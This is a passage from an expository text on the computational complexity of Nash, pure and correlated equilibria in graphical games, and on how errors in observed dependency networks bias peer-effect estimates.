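These segments form a continuous S-shaped line when drawn with c on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. The line goes right along the bottom, up to the middle, back to the left, up again, and right along the top.

C is indifferent when b = ¾, prefers the first action when b is lower, and prefers the second when b is higher. If c were 1, B would play the first action for certain, and if c were 0, B would play the second for certain. C would want to switch in either case, so C must mix, which requires b = ¾. In the table, b = ¾ is possible only at c = ¼, where the witness is a = 1. The game's only equilibrium is therefore (a, b, c) = (1, ¾, ¼).

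The tables can become large on bigger trees. If V has two children whose tables each allow several intervals for the same v, the algorithm must combine every interval of one with every interval of the other, and each combination can produce two new rectangles. Kearns and colleagues bound the number of rectangles by 3^n for n players, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 players. The running time is exponential in the worst case.

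### A faster algorithm with an error

In 2001, Littman and colleagues announced an algorithm that was supposed to find one exact equilibrium of any two-action game on a tree, in time proportional to n²·log n + n²·2^(d+1). Instead of the full table, each player would keep only one response to each strategy of the parent. This response is a step function, and at its breakpoints the player may choose any value between the two steps. To construct it, the algorithm starts at the parent's strategy 0 and chooses the horizontal segment of the table that extends furthest to the right. At the end of that segment, it jumps to whichever segment goes furthest from there, and repeats. Each player's function then has at most two more breakpoints than the functions of the player's children combined, so the root's function has at most 2n.

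Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, showed that the output is not always a Nash equilibrium. The error occurs on the second chain. The segment in B's table that extends furthest right from c = 0 is b = 0, which ends at c = ¾. From there, the segment that extends furthest right is b = 1. The step function is therefore 0 below ¾ and 1 above it, and at c = ¾ it permits every b between 0 and 1.

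C needs b = ¾ to be indifferent, and the step function includes this value at c = ¾, so the algorithm sets c = ¾, b = ¾ and a = 1. But B then expects 1.25 from the first action and 0.25 from the second, so B would gain 0.25 by always choosing the first. At c = ¾, the full table has an entry of 1 only for b between 0 and ½ and for b = 1. The algorithm left out the S-shaped middle of the table, which discarded c = ¼, the only value of c where b = ¾ works, and it treated the jump at c = ¾ as a genuine segment.

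### Chains and branching trees

Elkind and colleagues also found that exact equilibria are easy to compute on some trees. If the graph is a chain, the full tables stay small, and their algorithm computes all the equilibria of a two-action game in quadratic time. The same approach gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every graph in which no player has more than two neighbours, which includes cycles as well as chains. The tables stay small because each step along the chain adds at most two endpoints to the rectangles' sides, and the number of rectangles is polynomial in the number of endpoints. The last table in a chain of 100 players therefore has only about 200 endpoints.

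Branching removes this guarantee. Elkind and colleagues' algorithm still works on any tree, but it can take exponential time even if each player has only a few neighbours. They show that the same is true of any algorithm that passes tables to the root and then reads the strategies back, even on trees of pathwidth 2. Pathwidth is defined like treewidth, except that the bags must form a line instead of a tree, so one can sweep these trees from end to end while holding at most three players at a time.

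This lower bound applies to only one approach, and a different kind of algorithm might find a single equilibrium quickly without representing the others. It is unknown whether such an algorithm exists for two-action games on trees, even for polymatrix games, as Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani note in *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020, revised October 2026). *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) still repeats the original claim, listing games on trees among those with a polynomial-time exact algorithm and citing Kearns and colleagues, whose exact algorithm takes exponential time.

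### Choosing among the equilibria

Full tables take a lot of computation, but they let us choose an equilibrium rather than take the first one the algorithm finds. Kearns and colleagues describe how to add payoffs to the approximate tables to find an equilibrium that is roughly best for a chosen player, for the total payoff or for the worst-off player. Finding such equilibria exactly is NP-hard even with two players, if they can have many actions. Littman and colleagues acknowledged that their shortcut gave up this choice because it discards equilibria at many stages.

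For exact equilibria there is a further obstacle. Every two-action game on a tree with rational payoffs has at least one equilibrium in rational probabilities, unlike Nash's three-player example. The best equilibrium may still be irrational. Elkind and colleagues give a chain U–V–W in which U always gets 0 and W gets 1 for differing from V. They choose V's payoffs so that V is indifferent exactly when w = (u + 1)/(u + 2). In every equilibrium v = ½ and w takes that value, while u can be anything. The total payoff is

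(3 − u)(u + 1)/(u + 2) + ½,

which is largest at u = √5 − 2, or about 0.236. With longer chains they can make the best equilibrium require any algebraic number between 0 and 1, meaning any root of a polynomial with integer coefficients.

Such a number can't be written as a fraction, so they look instead for an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the best. On a chain, or on any bounded-degree tree whose tables stay small, their algorithm finds one in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and the largest payoff. It can also find an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff no more than ε below a prescribed minimum, if some equilibrium meets all the minimums.

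### More than two actions

When each player has m actions, a mixed strategy consists of m probabilities, and the tables need an index for every combination of them. Kearns and colleagues' approximate algorithm still works, but it takes time exponential in m. They also use it on graphs with cycles, by merging players into groups until the graph becomes a tree. Each group then acts as a single player with many actions.

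Two players joined by an edge form a tree, so an algorithm that solved every game on a tree in polynomial time, whatever the number of actions, would also solve every two-player game in polynomial time. No such algorithm is known. The approximation schemes above therefore assume that the number of actions, m, is bounded.

For polymatrix games with many actions, *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Tree Polymatrix Games* (Barman, Ligett and Piliouras, 2016) replaces the grid with mixed strategies that a player can carry out by drawing at random from a list of b = 8·ln(8mn/ε)/ε² actions, which may include repeats. An ε-Nash equilibrium of this form always exists. The algorithm passes tables of these strategies up the tree and uses linear programming to test whether a player's children have suitable responses. For fixed ε, its running time is m raised to a power that grows with the logarithms of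 m and n, which is slightly more than polynomial.

The list is long in practice. With 20 players and ε = 0.1, it has more entries than a player has actions unless m exceeds about 13,500. The method also guarantees only one approximate equilibrium, whereas Ortiz's grid contains one near every exact equilibrium. It requires that no single neighbour contribute too much to a player's payoff, which Ortiz and Irfan do not require.

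Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete on trees with 20 actions per player and on chains with 400. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PPAD-complete problem, and finding one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class.

The proof uses a chain of players to do arithmetic. Each player on the chain has ten pairs of actions, and the probability of the first action in a pair encodes a number between 0 and 0.1. The encoding requires each pair to have a total probability of exactly 0.1, so each player on the chain is given an extra neighbour. When the two choose the same pair, the neighbour gains and the player on the chain loses, so the player must spread their choices evenly over the ten pairs. The payoffs along the chain then force the encoded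 numbers to follow a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. An equilibrium corresponds to an input that the whole calculation returns unchanged, and finding such an input is PPAD-hard.

The extra neighbours make this graph a tree rather than a chain. To remove them, Deligkas and colleagues have each player on the chain also choose the action of the extra neighbour attached to the next player. Each player now picks a pair of actions, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 choices. On a chain, the problem is easy with two actions per player and hard with 400, so it must become hard somewhere in between, but nobody has yet found where.

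## Finding an equilibrium on other graphs

TreeNash relies on splitting a tree by removing one player. Splitting a 100 by 100 grid in half means removing about 100 players. Each player in the grid has at most four neighbours and a small payoff table, so the game is short to write down, but games on graphs like this are, as far as anyone knows, hard to solve.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if each player has only two actions and at most three neighbours. Such a game with 1,000 players takes at most 16,000 numbers to describe, so the difficulty doesn't come from the size of the input.

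### The puzzle behind PPAD

Papadimitriou defined PPAD using a puzzle about a directed graph. Every vertex has at most one arrow pointing in and at most one pointing out, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. There may be 2^100 vertices, far too many to list, but a short program computes the vertices immediately before and after any one of them. Given one vertex where a path starts, the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the known start can't loop back on itself and the graph is finite. Following the arrows from that start eventually reaches an answer, but it may take 2^99 steps.

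PPAD contains every problem that translates efficiently into this puzzle. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if the puzzle also translates efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem such as finding equilibria would solve the puzzle too. If P equalled NP, both would have fast algorithms, so the assumption that PPAD problems are hard is stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Arithmetic with mixed strategies

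Like the proof for trees and chains, the hardness proof for two actions encodes a calculation in the game. The probability that a player chooses their first action represents a number between 0 and 1, and the payoffs force these numbers to satisfy equations.

Here is a gadget for addition. Players X and Y hold the inputs x and y, Z will hold the sum, and W is a helper who plays the first action with probability w. Their payoffs are as follows.

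| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | ½ if X plays first, plus ½ if Y plays first | ½ if Z plays first |
| **Z** | 1 if W plays first | 1 if W plays second |

W has three neighbours and Z has one. W expects (x + y)/2 from the first action and z/2 from the second. If z were larger than x + y, W would always play the second action and Z would match it, so z would be 0, a contradiction. If z is smaller than x + y, W and Z both always play the first action, so z is 1, which is possible only if x + y is more than 1. In every equilibrium, therefore, z is x + y, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. With x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, Z plays the first action with probability 0.7 and W with probability ½.

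Small changes to W's payoffs make the gadget compute other operations. Without Y, the gadget copies x, so many later gadgets can use the same number without any player having too many connections. If W is rewarded for the first action only when X and Y both choose their first actions, then z = xy. If Y's contribution is moved to W's payoff for the second action, then z = x − y, or 0 if that is negative.

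The difficulty comes from feeding a result back into its own calculation. Suppose W's first action pays ¾ when Z plays first and ¼ when Z plays second, and W's second action pays 1 when Z plays first and 0 otherwise. W then compares ¼ + z/2 with z, and Z still wants to match W. In equilibrium z must equal ¼ + z/2, so z = ½. With enough gadgets, a game can solve the same kind of equation for any function that a small arithmetic circuit computes, so its equilibria again correspond to inputs that the function returns unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function of this kind has such an input, but finding one is PPAD-hard.

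These circuits also need to compare numbers, which players in equilibrium can do only imperfectly. A player whose first action has payoff y and whose second has payoff x will play the first if x < y and the second if x > y, but may play any mix of the two if x = y. If a perfect comparison existed, one could build a game in which a number z, represented by a player's strategy, had to be 1 when z was below ½ and 0 otherwise. That game would have no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. Much of the work in these proofs goes into handling unreliable comparisons.

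### How much error the proof tolerates

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy can fall short of a best response by up to ε. These errors build up as numbers pass from gadget to gadget, so the original proof covered only exponentially small ε. Rubinstein showed in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) that the problem stays PPAD-complete for some unspecified constant ε, even for polymatrix games in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

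Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games*, found the exact threshold at which approximating an equilibrium becomes easy in games with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below ½. At ½ it is trivial, because players who toss a fair coin play their better action at least half the time and so lose at most ½. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a better constant than coin tossing on all graphical games. The approximation schemes for trees achieve a much smaller ε, but they depend on the graph being a tree.

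Deligkas and colleagues also consider well-supported equilibria, in which players may use only actions within ε of the best one. An ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium lets a player occasionally choose a terrible action, because it limits only the player's average regret. For well-supported equilibria with at most d neighbours, where d is at least 2, the problem is easy when ε is at least 1 − 2/(2^d + 1) and PPAD-complete below that. The threshold is 0.6 for two neighbours and about 0.78 for three, and it approaches 1 as d grows. The algorithm that achieves this threshold repeatedly finds a player with an action that is within ε of best whatever the neighbours do, and fixes that action. When no such player remains, everyone else tosses a coin to choose an action.

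Arithmetic gadgets tolerate too little error to prove hardness this close to the trivial limits. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) showed that solving circuits of arithmetic and comparison gates is PPAD-complete if each gate may be off by a constant less than 1/6, and takes polynomial time if the allowed error is 1/6 or more. Deligkas and colleagues therefore start from Pure-Circuit, a problem in which every value is 0, 1 or undecided. A NOT or AND gate must be correct only when its inputs determine the output. A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

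In the game, a player represents 0 or 1 by always choosing one action, and represents an undecided value by mixing. The NOT gate is a player who gets 1 for differing from the input player and 0 for matching. If the input player never mixes, matching gives 1 less than differing, so it is ruled out for every ε below 1.

A simplified version of the PURIFY gadget has k players who each copy the input player, and two output players. One output player should choose the second action unless all k copies choose the first, and the other should choose the first action unless all k copies choose the second. If the copies mix, at least one of these exceptions has probability at most 1/2^k, so at least one output player faces a nearly certain choice and can't mix. With ε = 0.9, five copies are enough.

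A further relaxation lets some players ignore their incentives altogether. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds that finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-hard even then. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) states it for Pure-Circuit as the claim that, for some constant δ, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos mention a recent manuscript, generated with an OpenAI model, that contains a claimed proof of a version in which the instances stay almost as small as the originals. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for their arithmetic circuits when more than a fifth of the gates may fail, which limits how large the fraction can be. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) relies on a stronger conjecture, that when a small fraction of players may fail, the time needed is close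 to exponential in the number of players, even for polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player.

### Pure equilibria

A game may have no pure equilibrium. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even when neighbourhoods have at most three players. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and none has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

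A reduction from 3-SAT shows why it is hard to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses that must all hold, each of the form "A or B or not C" with at most three variables. In the game, each variable is a player who gets the same payoff from true and false. Each clause is a player who chooses yes or no and gets 1 for correctly reporting whether its variable players satisfy the clause. Each clause also has two more players, who play Matching Pennies if the report is no and always get 0 if it is yes. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, so the game has one exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Every player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

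On graphs of low treewidth, an algorithm can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists by treating the game as a constraint satisfaction problem. Each player is a variable whose value is an action. Each player also contributes one constraint, which allows only the combinations of its own and its neighbours' actions in which it is best responding. A pure equilibrium is an assignment that satisfies every constraint.

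On the road with 20 owners and three kinds of building, an algorithm can work from north to south, one facing pair of plots at a time. For each of the 3^4 = 81 combinations of buildings on two consecutive pairs, it records whether the owners further north can build something that leaves every owner north of the second pair best responding. Moving down one pair means checking the 3^6 = 729 combinations for three consecutive pairs. The whole road takes about 6,000 checks, whereas checking every profile would mean going through about 3.5 billion. Doubling the road's length roughly doubles the work.

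The sweep has to store the strategies of neighbours as well as those of the players at the current position, since a best response depends on both. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to m^((d+1)·treewidth), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the game. In 2015, Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed an algorithm without d in the exponent. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, found a flaw in that algorithm and showed that no algorithm with such a running time exists unless FPT = W[1].

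The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] concerns finding k vertices in a graph of n vertices that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps, and the assumption says that no algorithm brings this down to F(k)·n^c, with c independent of k. Lampis and Lu translate this problem into a game with two actions per player. A group of about log₂ n players represents each of the k chosen vertices, since that many yes-or-no choices can name any of n vertices. For each pair of chosen vertices, a checking player looks at both groups and tests whether the two vertices are joined, and a Matching Pennies pair rules out any equilibrium in which they aren't. The treewidth is at most 3k² however large n is, because every edge has an end at a checking player or a Matching Pennies player. An algorithm whose running time was exponential only in the treewidth would therefore solve the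 original problem faster than the assumption allows. The standard algorithm isn't fast on this game because each checking player has about 2·log₂ n neighbours.

Lampis and Lu also improved the exponent. With three neighbours, the standard algorithm's exponent is 4 times the treewidth, and theirs is 3 times the treewidth or 2 times the pathwidth. Their algorithm is faster because it tracks fewer neighbours. At each point in a sweep, either at most half of a player's neighbours have already appeared or at most half are still to come, so the algorithm tracks only the smaller group, except at one moment when it checks all of them together. They show that improving the pathwidth result for odd d would be equivalent to refuting pw-SETH, the hypothesis that the standard algorithm for satisfiability on formulas of low pathwidth is essentially the best possible.

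Jiang and Safari asked which families of graphs make it easy to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, whatever the payoffs. A player who affects nobody can't prevent a pure equilibrium, since the others can settle first and this player can then respond. All such players can therefore be removed, then any who now affect nobody, and so on. If the neighbourhoods are bounded in size, the problem takes polynomial time exactly when the remaining graphs have bounded treewidth. In the example of the factory upstream of 29 fisheries, every player is removed, as in any graph without directed cycles. A family of ever larger square grids with influence running both ways is hard, because the treewidth grows with the grid. The hardness result uses a theorem by Grohe that assumes FPT ≠ W[1], and it requires games with any number of actions. When the number of actions is also bounded, Daskalakis and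 Papadimitriou showed that the problem still takes polynomial time if treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of players.

When players have many actions, a goal weaker than pure equilibrium can be easier to reach. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, ask only that no player choose an action strictly worse than all their others. With two actions this is the same as best responding, but the paper identifies a class of graphical games with many actions in which such a profile always exists and a randomised algorithm finds it in polynomial time. Deciding whether these games have a pure equilibrium is still NP-complete. A probabilistic argument suggests why the weaker goal is easier. If everyone chooses at random among m actions, each player makes the worst choice with probability at most 1/m, and whether this happens depends only on the choices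 of the player and their neighbours. The Lovász local lemma says that when such events are unlikely enough and each overlaps with few others, all of them can be avoided at once. If each player has three neighbours and influence runs both ways, 28 actions are enough to guarantee that such a profile exists.

### Lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely but doesn't show how long a problem takes. For more precise estimates, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Under a stronger version, SETH, c approaches 1 as the clauses get longer. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted both with an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)), apart from polynomial factors, when the length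 of the clauses is fixed. As Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the results that researchers derived from ETH and SETH have lost their support but aren't necessarily false.

One of those results is false. The construction from 3-SAT above, together with ETH, implied that deciding whether a sparse game has a pure equilibrium takes exponential time in the number of players. But a game where players have two actions and at most d neighbours each can be written as a formula with clauses of length at most d + 1, each forbidding one combination of actions in which some player isn't best responding. The new algorithm works on this formula, so it decides whether a pure equilibrium exists, and counts the pure equilibria, in less than exponential time.

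This makes no difference in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. A slightly weaker lower bound also still holds under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The hypothesis rules out time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every constant ε > 0, and the new algorithm isn't that fast. If the hypothesis is true, finding a pure equilibrium in a sparse game can't be done in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) either.

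The other assumptions in this section are still open. P ≠ NP and the hardness of PPAD never depended on ETH. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its failure removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] but doesn't refute it, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses FPT ≠ W[1] to recover many lower bounds that once relied on ETH. Lampis and Lu's optimality result assumes pw-SETH, which follows from a hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues list as open, that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length can't be solved much faster than by trying all 2^n assignments. A formula's pathwidth is always less than its number of variables, so an algorithm that refuted pw-SETH would refute that hypothesis too.

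### Why correlated equilibria are easier

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear. Let q be the mediator's distribution over profiles, and let q_i be the probabilities that it gives to each combination of actions by player i and i's neighbours. For every recommended action a and alternative b, player i must not gain by switching:

sum over a_N(i) of q_i(a, a_N(i)) · [U_i(a, a_N(i)) − U_i(b, a_N(i))] ≥ 0.

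A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy these inequalities, but its players randomise independently, so each q_i is a product of unknown probabilities. Those products let the gadgets above do arithmetic. Without the independence requirement, the inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so any mixture of two distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them.

The inequalities involve only the local probabilities q_i. For the road with 20 owners and three actions, there are 120 inequalities and 1,404 local probabilities, whereas a full distribution over profiles has about 3.5 billion probabilities. Kakade, Kearns, Langford and Ortiz used this in 2003 to show that correlated equilibria can be described as compactly as the game. Given any correlated equilibrium, take the distribution with the highest entropy (the most random one) among all those with the same local probabilities. It still satisfies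 every inequality and gives each player the same expected payoff as the original. It is a Markov random field, a product of factors with one factor for each local payoff table, so it takes about as many numbers to describe as the game does.

Finding those numbers is harder when the graph has cycles, because local probabilities can agree without coming from any distribution over all the players' actions. Suppose five players sit in a circle with two actions each, and under the local probabilities every three consecutive players alternate, as 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, with probability ½ each. Any two overlapping groups give the same probabilities for the players they share, yet five players in a circle can't all differ from both neighbours.

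Low treewidth solves this, as it does for pure equilibria. On the road, the algorithm can take as unknowns the probabilities for every three consecutive pairs of plots, 8·729 = 5,832 in all, and require overlapping groups to agree. Since the groups form a line, agreement guarantees that some overall distribution matches them all. The total payoff is also linear in the unknowns, so linear programming finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) showed how to do this in polynomial time whenever treewidth is bounded.

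They also found a way to compute one correlated equilibrium on any graph. Suppose every possible switch by a player from an action a to an action b has a non-negative weight, treated as the rate at which the player abandons a for b. Each player then has a mixed strategy that these rates leave unchanged, because as much probability flows into each action as flows out. If everyone plays such a strategy independently, the weighted total of all the expected gains from switching is zero whatever the payoffs are, because every gain from moving into an action cancels against a loss from moving out of it.

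The algorithm uses this fact repeatedly, choosing weights, finding independent strategies that cancel them out, and using those strategies to choose new weights. After polynomially many rounds, some mixture of the strategies found so far must satisfy every inequality, and a small linear program finds it. Each round requires expected payoffs under independent strategies, which are quick to compute from the local tables. The mediator can then draw one of the listed combinations of strategies and draw each player's action independently from it. Players can also approach correlated equilibrium through repeated play, without any central computation.

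In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) extend the treewidth approach to groups who might deviate together. There may be no distribution that is safe against every group, so they look for the one that minimises the largest average gain any group could make. Their algorithm is exponential only in the treewidth of a graph that joins two players whenever both affect the same player's payoff. Their proof that this dependence is unavoidable assumed SETH, so that lower bound no longer has any support, but the algorithm doesn't depend on SETH.

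### Methods for graphs with cycles

PPAD-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every game, but not one that works well on the games people want to solve. Three approaches handle mixed equilibria on graphs with cycles.

Kearns and colleagues suggested merging vertices to turn the graph into a tree, so that TreeNash applies. On the road, each pair of facing owners becomes one vertex and the road becomes a chain. If each owner has two actions and ε is 0.1, Ortiz's grid gives each owner 121 strategies. The table between neighbouring pairs then has 121^4 entries, about 214 million, and filling it in requires checking 121^6 combinations, about 3 trillion. At a billion per second, this takes about 52 minutes for each pair. If the players were arranged in a 10 by 10 grid, each merged vertex would contain ten players and a single table would have 121^20 entries.

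NashProp, which Ortiz and Kearns introduced in 2003, passes TreeNash's tables along every edge in both directions, without merging. Every entry starts at 1. In each round, a player changes an entry to 0 if no strategies that the current tables allow for the player's other neighbours would make the player's own strategy in that entry an approximate best response. Entries change only from 1 to 0, so the process always stops, and it never rules out an approximate equilibrium on the grid. On a tree, every entry that survives belongs to such an equilibrium. On a graph with cycles, some entries may survive without belonging to one, for the same reason that the five players in a circle can satisfy every local check. A second phase then searches among the surviving strategies. Ortiz and Kearns reported that the tables often settled in about a dozen rounds on graphs with hundreds of players and many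 cycles. The size of each table still depends on the grid, and the final search is not guaranteed to be quick.

The continuation method looks for an exact equilibrium. It starts by adding a large bonus to each player's payoff for one chosen action, so that everyone plays that action. It then gradually removes the bonuses and follows the equilibrium as it changes. In Matching Pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and both players get a bonus λ for heads. When λ is more than 2, both choose heads. At λ = 2, the player who wants the coins to differ becomes indifferent, and that player's probability of heads falls from 1 to 0 while λ stays at 2. As λ then falls from 2 to 0, the player who wants a match chooses heads with probability ½ + λ/4 and the other with probability ½ − λ/4. At λ = 0, both probabilities are ½, which is the game's equilibrium. In other games, λ may have to rise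 for a while before it can fall again.

To choose a direction at each step, the method uses the change in each player's payoff from each action when another player's probabilities change slightly. Blum and colleagues made this calculation fast for graphical games. On the road with 20 owners and three actions, calculating the effect of one owner's choice on another's payoff from the normal form requires a sum over 3^18, or about 387 million, combinations of the other owners' actions. With the local tables, the sum has at most nine terms, and owners who aren't neighbours need no calculation because the effect is zero.

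The method works on graphs of any shape and always finds at least one equilibrium, but the path it follows can be very long. In the experiments by Blum and colleagues, it took about as long as earlier approximate algorithms, and often less. It can start from an approximate equilibrium found by another algorithm and move to an exact one, which helps because a fine enough grid often takes too much computation. It sometimes finds several equilibria, but it won't reliably find a particular one. Blum and colleagues proved that finding any equilibrium beyond a single trivial one is NP-hard in graphical games.

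## Where the graph comes from, and what an error in it costs

The algorithms described so far all take the dependency graph as an input. Kearns and colleagues made the graph part of the game's definition, so they didn't need to explain how anyone would discover it. That becomes a problem when the game is supposed to describe a particular market or village. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, point out that most work on computing equilibria assumes the game is already available or designed by hand. They think designing it by hand may be possible with a handful of players, but generally not with tens.

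### Graphs that a designer sets

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the dependency graph by deciding what to pay each subject for. If the experimenter arranges subjects in a network and pays them for choosing a different colour from each of their neighbours, the network is the dependency graph. In other experiments, the network shown on the screen differs from the dependency graph.

Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, placed 36 students in a network and asked each to choose red or blue. The students had one minute, could change colour as often as they liked, and could see only their network neighbours' current colours. The experimenters paid everyone if all 36 agreed in time, and nobody otherwise. Some students earned more if the group settled on red and others if it settled on blue, for example $1.25 against $0.75. With only two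 players, this would be much like the film game.

If one student holds out, nobody is paid, so each student's action can affect every other student's payoff. The dependency graph is therefore complete whichever network the experimenters choose, and the network determines only who sees whom. A student whose neighbours all agree with them still earns nothing if someone elsewhere in the network disagrees, so a payoff table indexed by the neighbours' colours would be wrong.

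The payoffs alone also predict very little. If we treat the final choices as a game in which everyone moves once, almost every profile is a pure equilibrium. When at least two students choose each colour, no single switch can produce agreement, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only exceptions are the 72 profiles with exactly one dissenter, out of about 69 billion.

What the students could see made a large difference. The experimenters used nine networks, each with about 101 edges, and ran each one three times under each of three payment schemes. The students agreed in 55 of the 81 rounds, in 43.9 seconds on average. In 27 rounds, the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected students preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. The group agreed in 24 of these rounds, always on the colour the well-connected minority preferred.

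In the other 54 rounds, two groups of 18 had opposite preferences, and the students agreed in only 31. They did better when a few students had many connections (20 of 27 rounds) than when the experimenters placed the edges at random (11 of 27). They also did better when most connections ran between the two groups (14 of 18) than when connections were balanced or mostly within the groups (17 of 36). The same 36 students played every round in one session, so these counts are weaker evidence about people in general than results from 81 separate groups would be.

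Engineers also set the connections in a computer network, so if a machine shares its load only with the machines it connects to, its neighbours are known. But two machines that never exchange work can still slow each other down if they send data over the same cable. The wiring diagram then leaves out an edge of the dependency graph.

### Stand-ins for the graph

Nobody designs the dependency graph of a village or an industry, so analysts use something they can observe instead. The settings that Kearns and colleagues had in mind suggest using, for example, a map of sales territories or an organisation chart. Other analysts use friendship surveys. A map shows which salespeople work in adjoining regions, but not whether customers order from a salesperson at the other end of the country. To check the map, an analyst would need to know how each salesperson's payoff depends on what the others do,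 and Honorio and Ortiz note that such information is often private. They infer games from votes in the US Congress instead, and acknowledge that nobody can validate the results.

Economists who estimate peer effects, or how far people's behaviour or outcomes depend on those around them, need a graph for a similar reason, and they have measured the errors that an incomplete graph causes. Marray (2024), in *Estimating Spillover Effects from Sampled Connections*, surveyed three leading economics journals from January 2020 to September 2024 and found 30 papers that measured such effects, 21 of which relied on an imperfectly observed network. Some researchers assume that everyone in a village lends to everyone else there, which adds edges that don't exist. Others use the customers that listed US companies have to disclose, which leaves out those that account for less than 10% of sales.

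Surveys miss links when interviewers reach only some of the people. Chandrasekhar and Lewis (2016) found in *Econometrics of Sampled Networks* that the median applied study sampled 42% of the network's members. The share of links recorded can be much lower than the share of people sampled. If interviewers reach a random third of the households and record only the links between them, they capture about one link in nine, because both households must be in the sample.

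Chandrasekhar and Lewis simulated studies with a sampling rate of one third. Estimates of how a village's network affects the whole village were off by 90% on average, and estimates of how a household's position affects that household were off by 63%. In data on the spread of microfinance through 43 Indian villages, the raw survey gave an estimate of the influence of neighbours' decisions that was 60% smaller than the corrected one in one case and had the opposite sign in another. Their correction uses household traits such as location and caste to estimate how likely each missing link is, then averages over the possibilities. In the simulations it reduced the median bias to 5.7% for villages and 1.4% for households, though it depends on a good model of how people form links.

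Many surveys also limit how many friends a person can name. Griffith (2022), in *Name Your Friends, but Only Five*, found that such caps made peer influence look smaller in two data sets. Add Health, a widely used study of American adolescents, let students name up to five male and five female friends. The cap may not be its main problem, because at least 75% of respondents named fewer friends in a category than the limit allowed, according to *Censoring Outdegree Compromises Inferences of Social Network Peer Effects and Autocorrelation* (2010).

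Many of the named friends don't appear in the data, which is a larger problem. Boucher and Houndetoungan (2025), in *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data*, examined 33 Add Health schools with fewer than 200 students each. The data contained 10,163 friendships within the schools, and another 7,830 were missing, for example because no student in the database matched the name. Filling in the missing links with a statistical model made the estimated effect of friends' academic achievement on a student's own 1.5 times larger. Almost all of the change came from the unmatched names rather than the cap. Boucher and Houndetoungan don't claim that either estimate is causal, since students choose their friends and may choose them for reasons related to schoolwork.

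Missing links can also make an effect look too large. Suppose every friend who receives tutoring raises a student's score by one point, and the survey misses half of each student's tutored friends. A student with two recorded tutored friends has four and gains four points, so each recorded friend appears to be worth two points. The outcome in this example depends on the total over all friends. If it depends on their average instead, missing friends usually make the recorded average a noisier version of the true one, and the estimated effect shrinks. Marray applied the Add Health cap on female friends to simulated networks where totals matter, and the estimates averaged more than one and a half times the true effect. In data on how extreme weather at one US company affects others through supply links, correcting for undisclosed customers halved the estimate.

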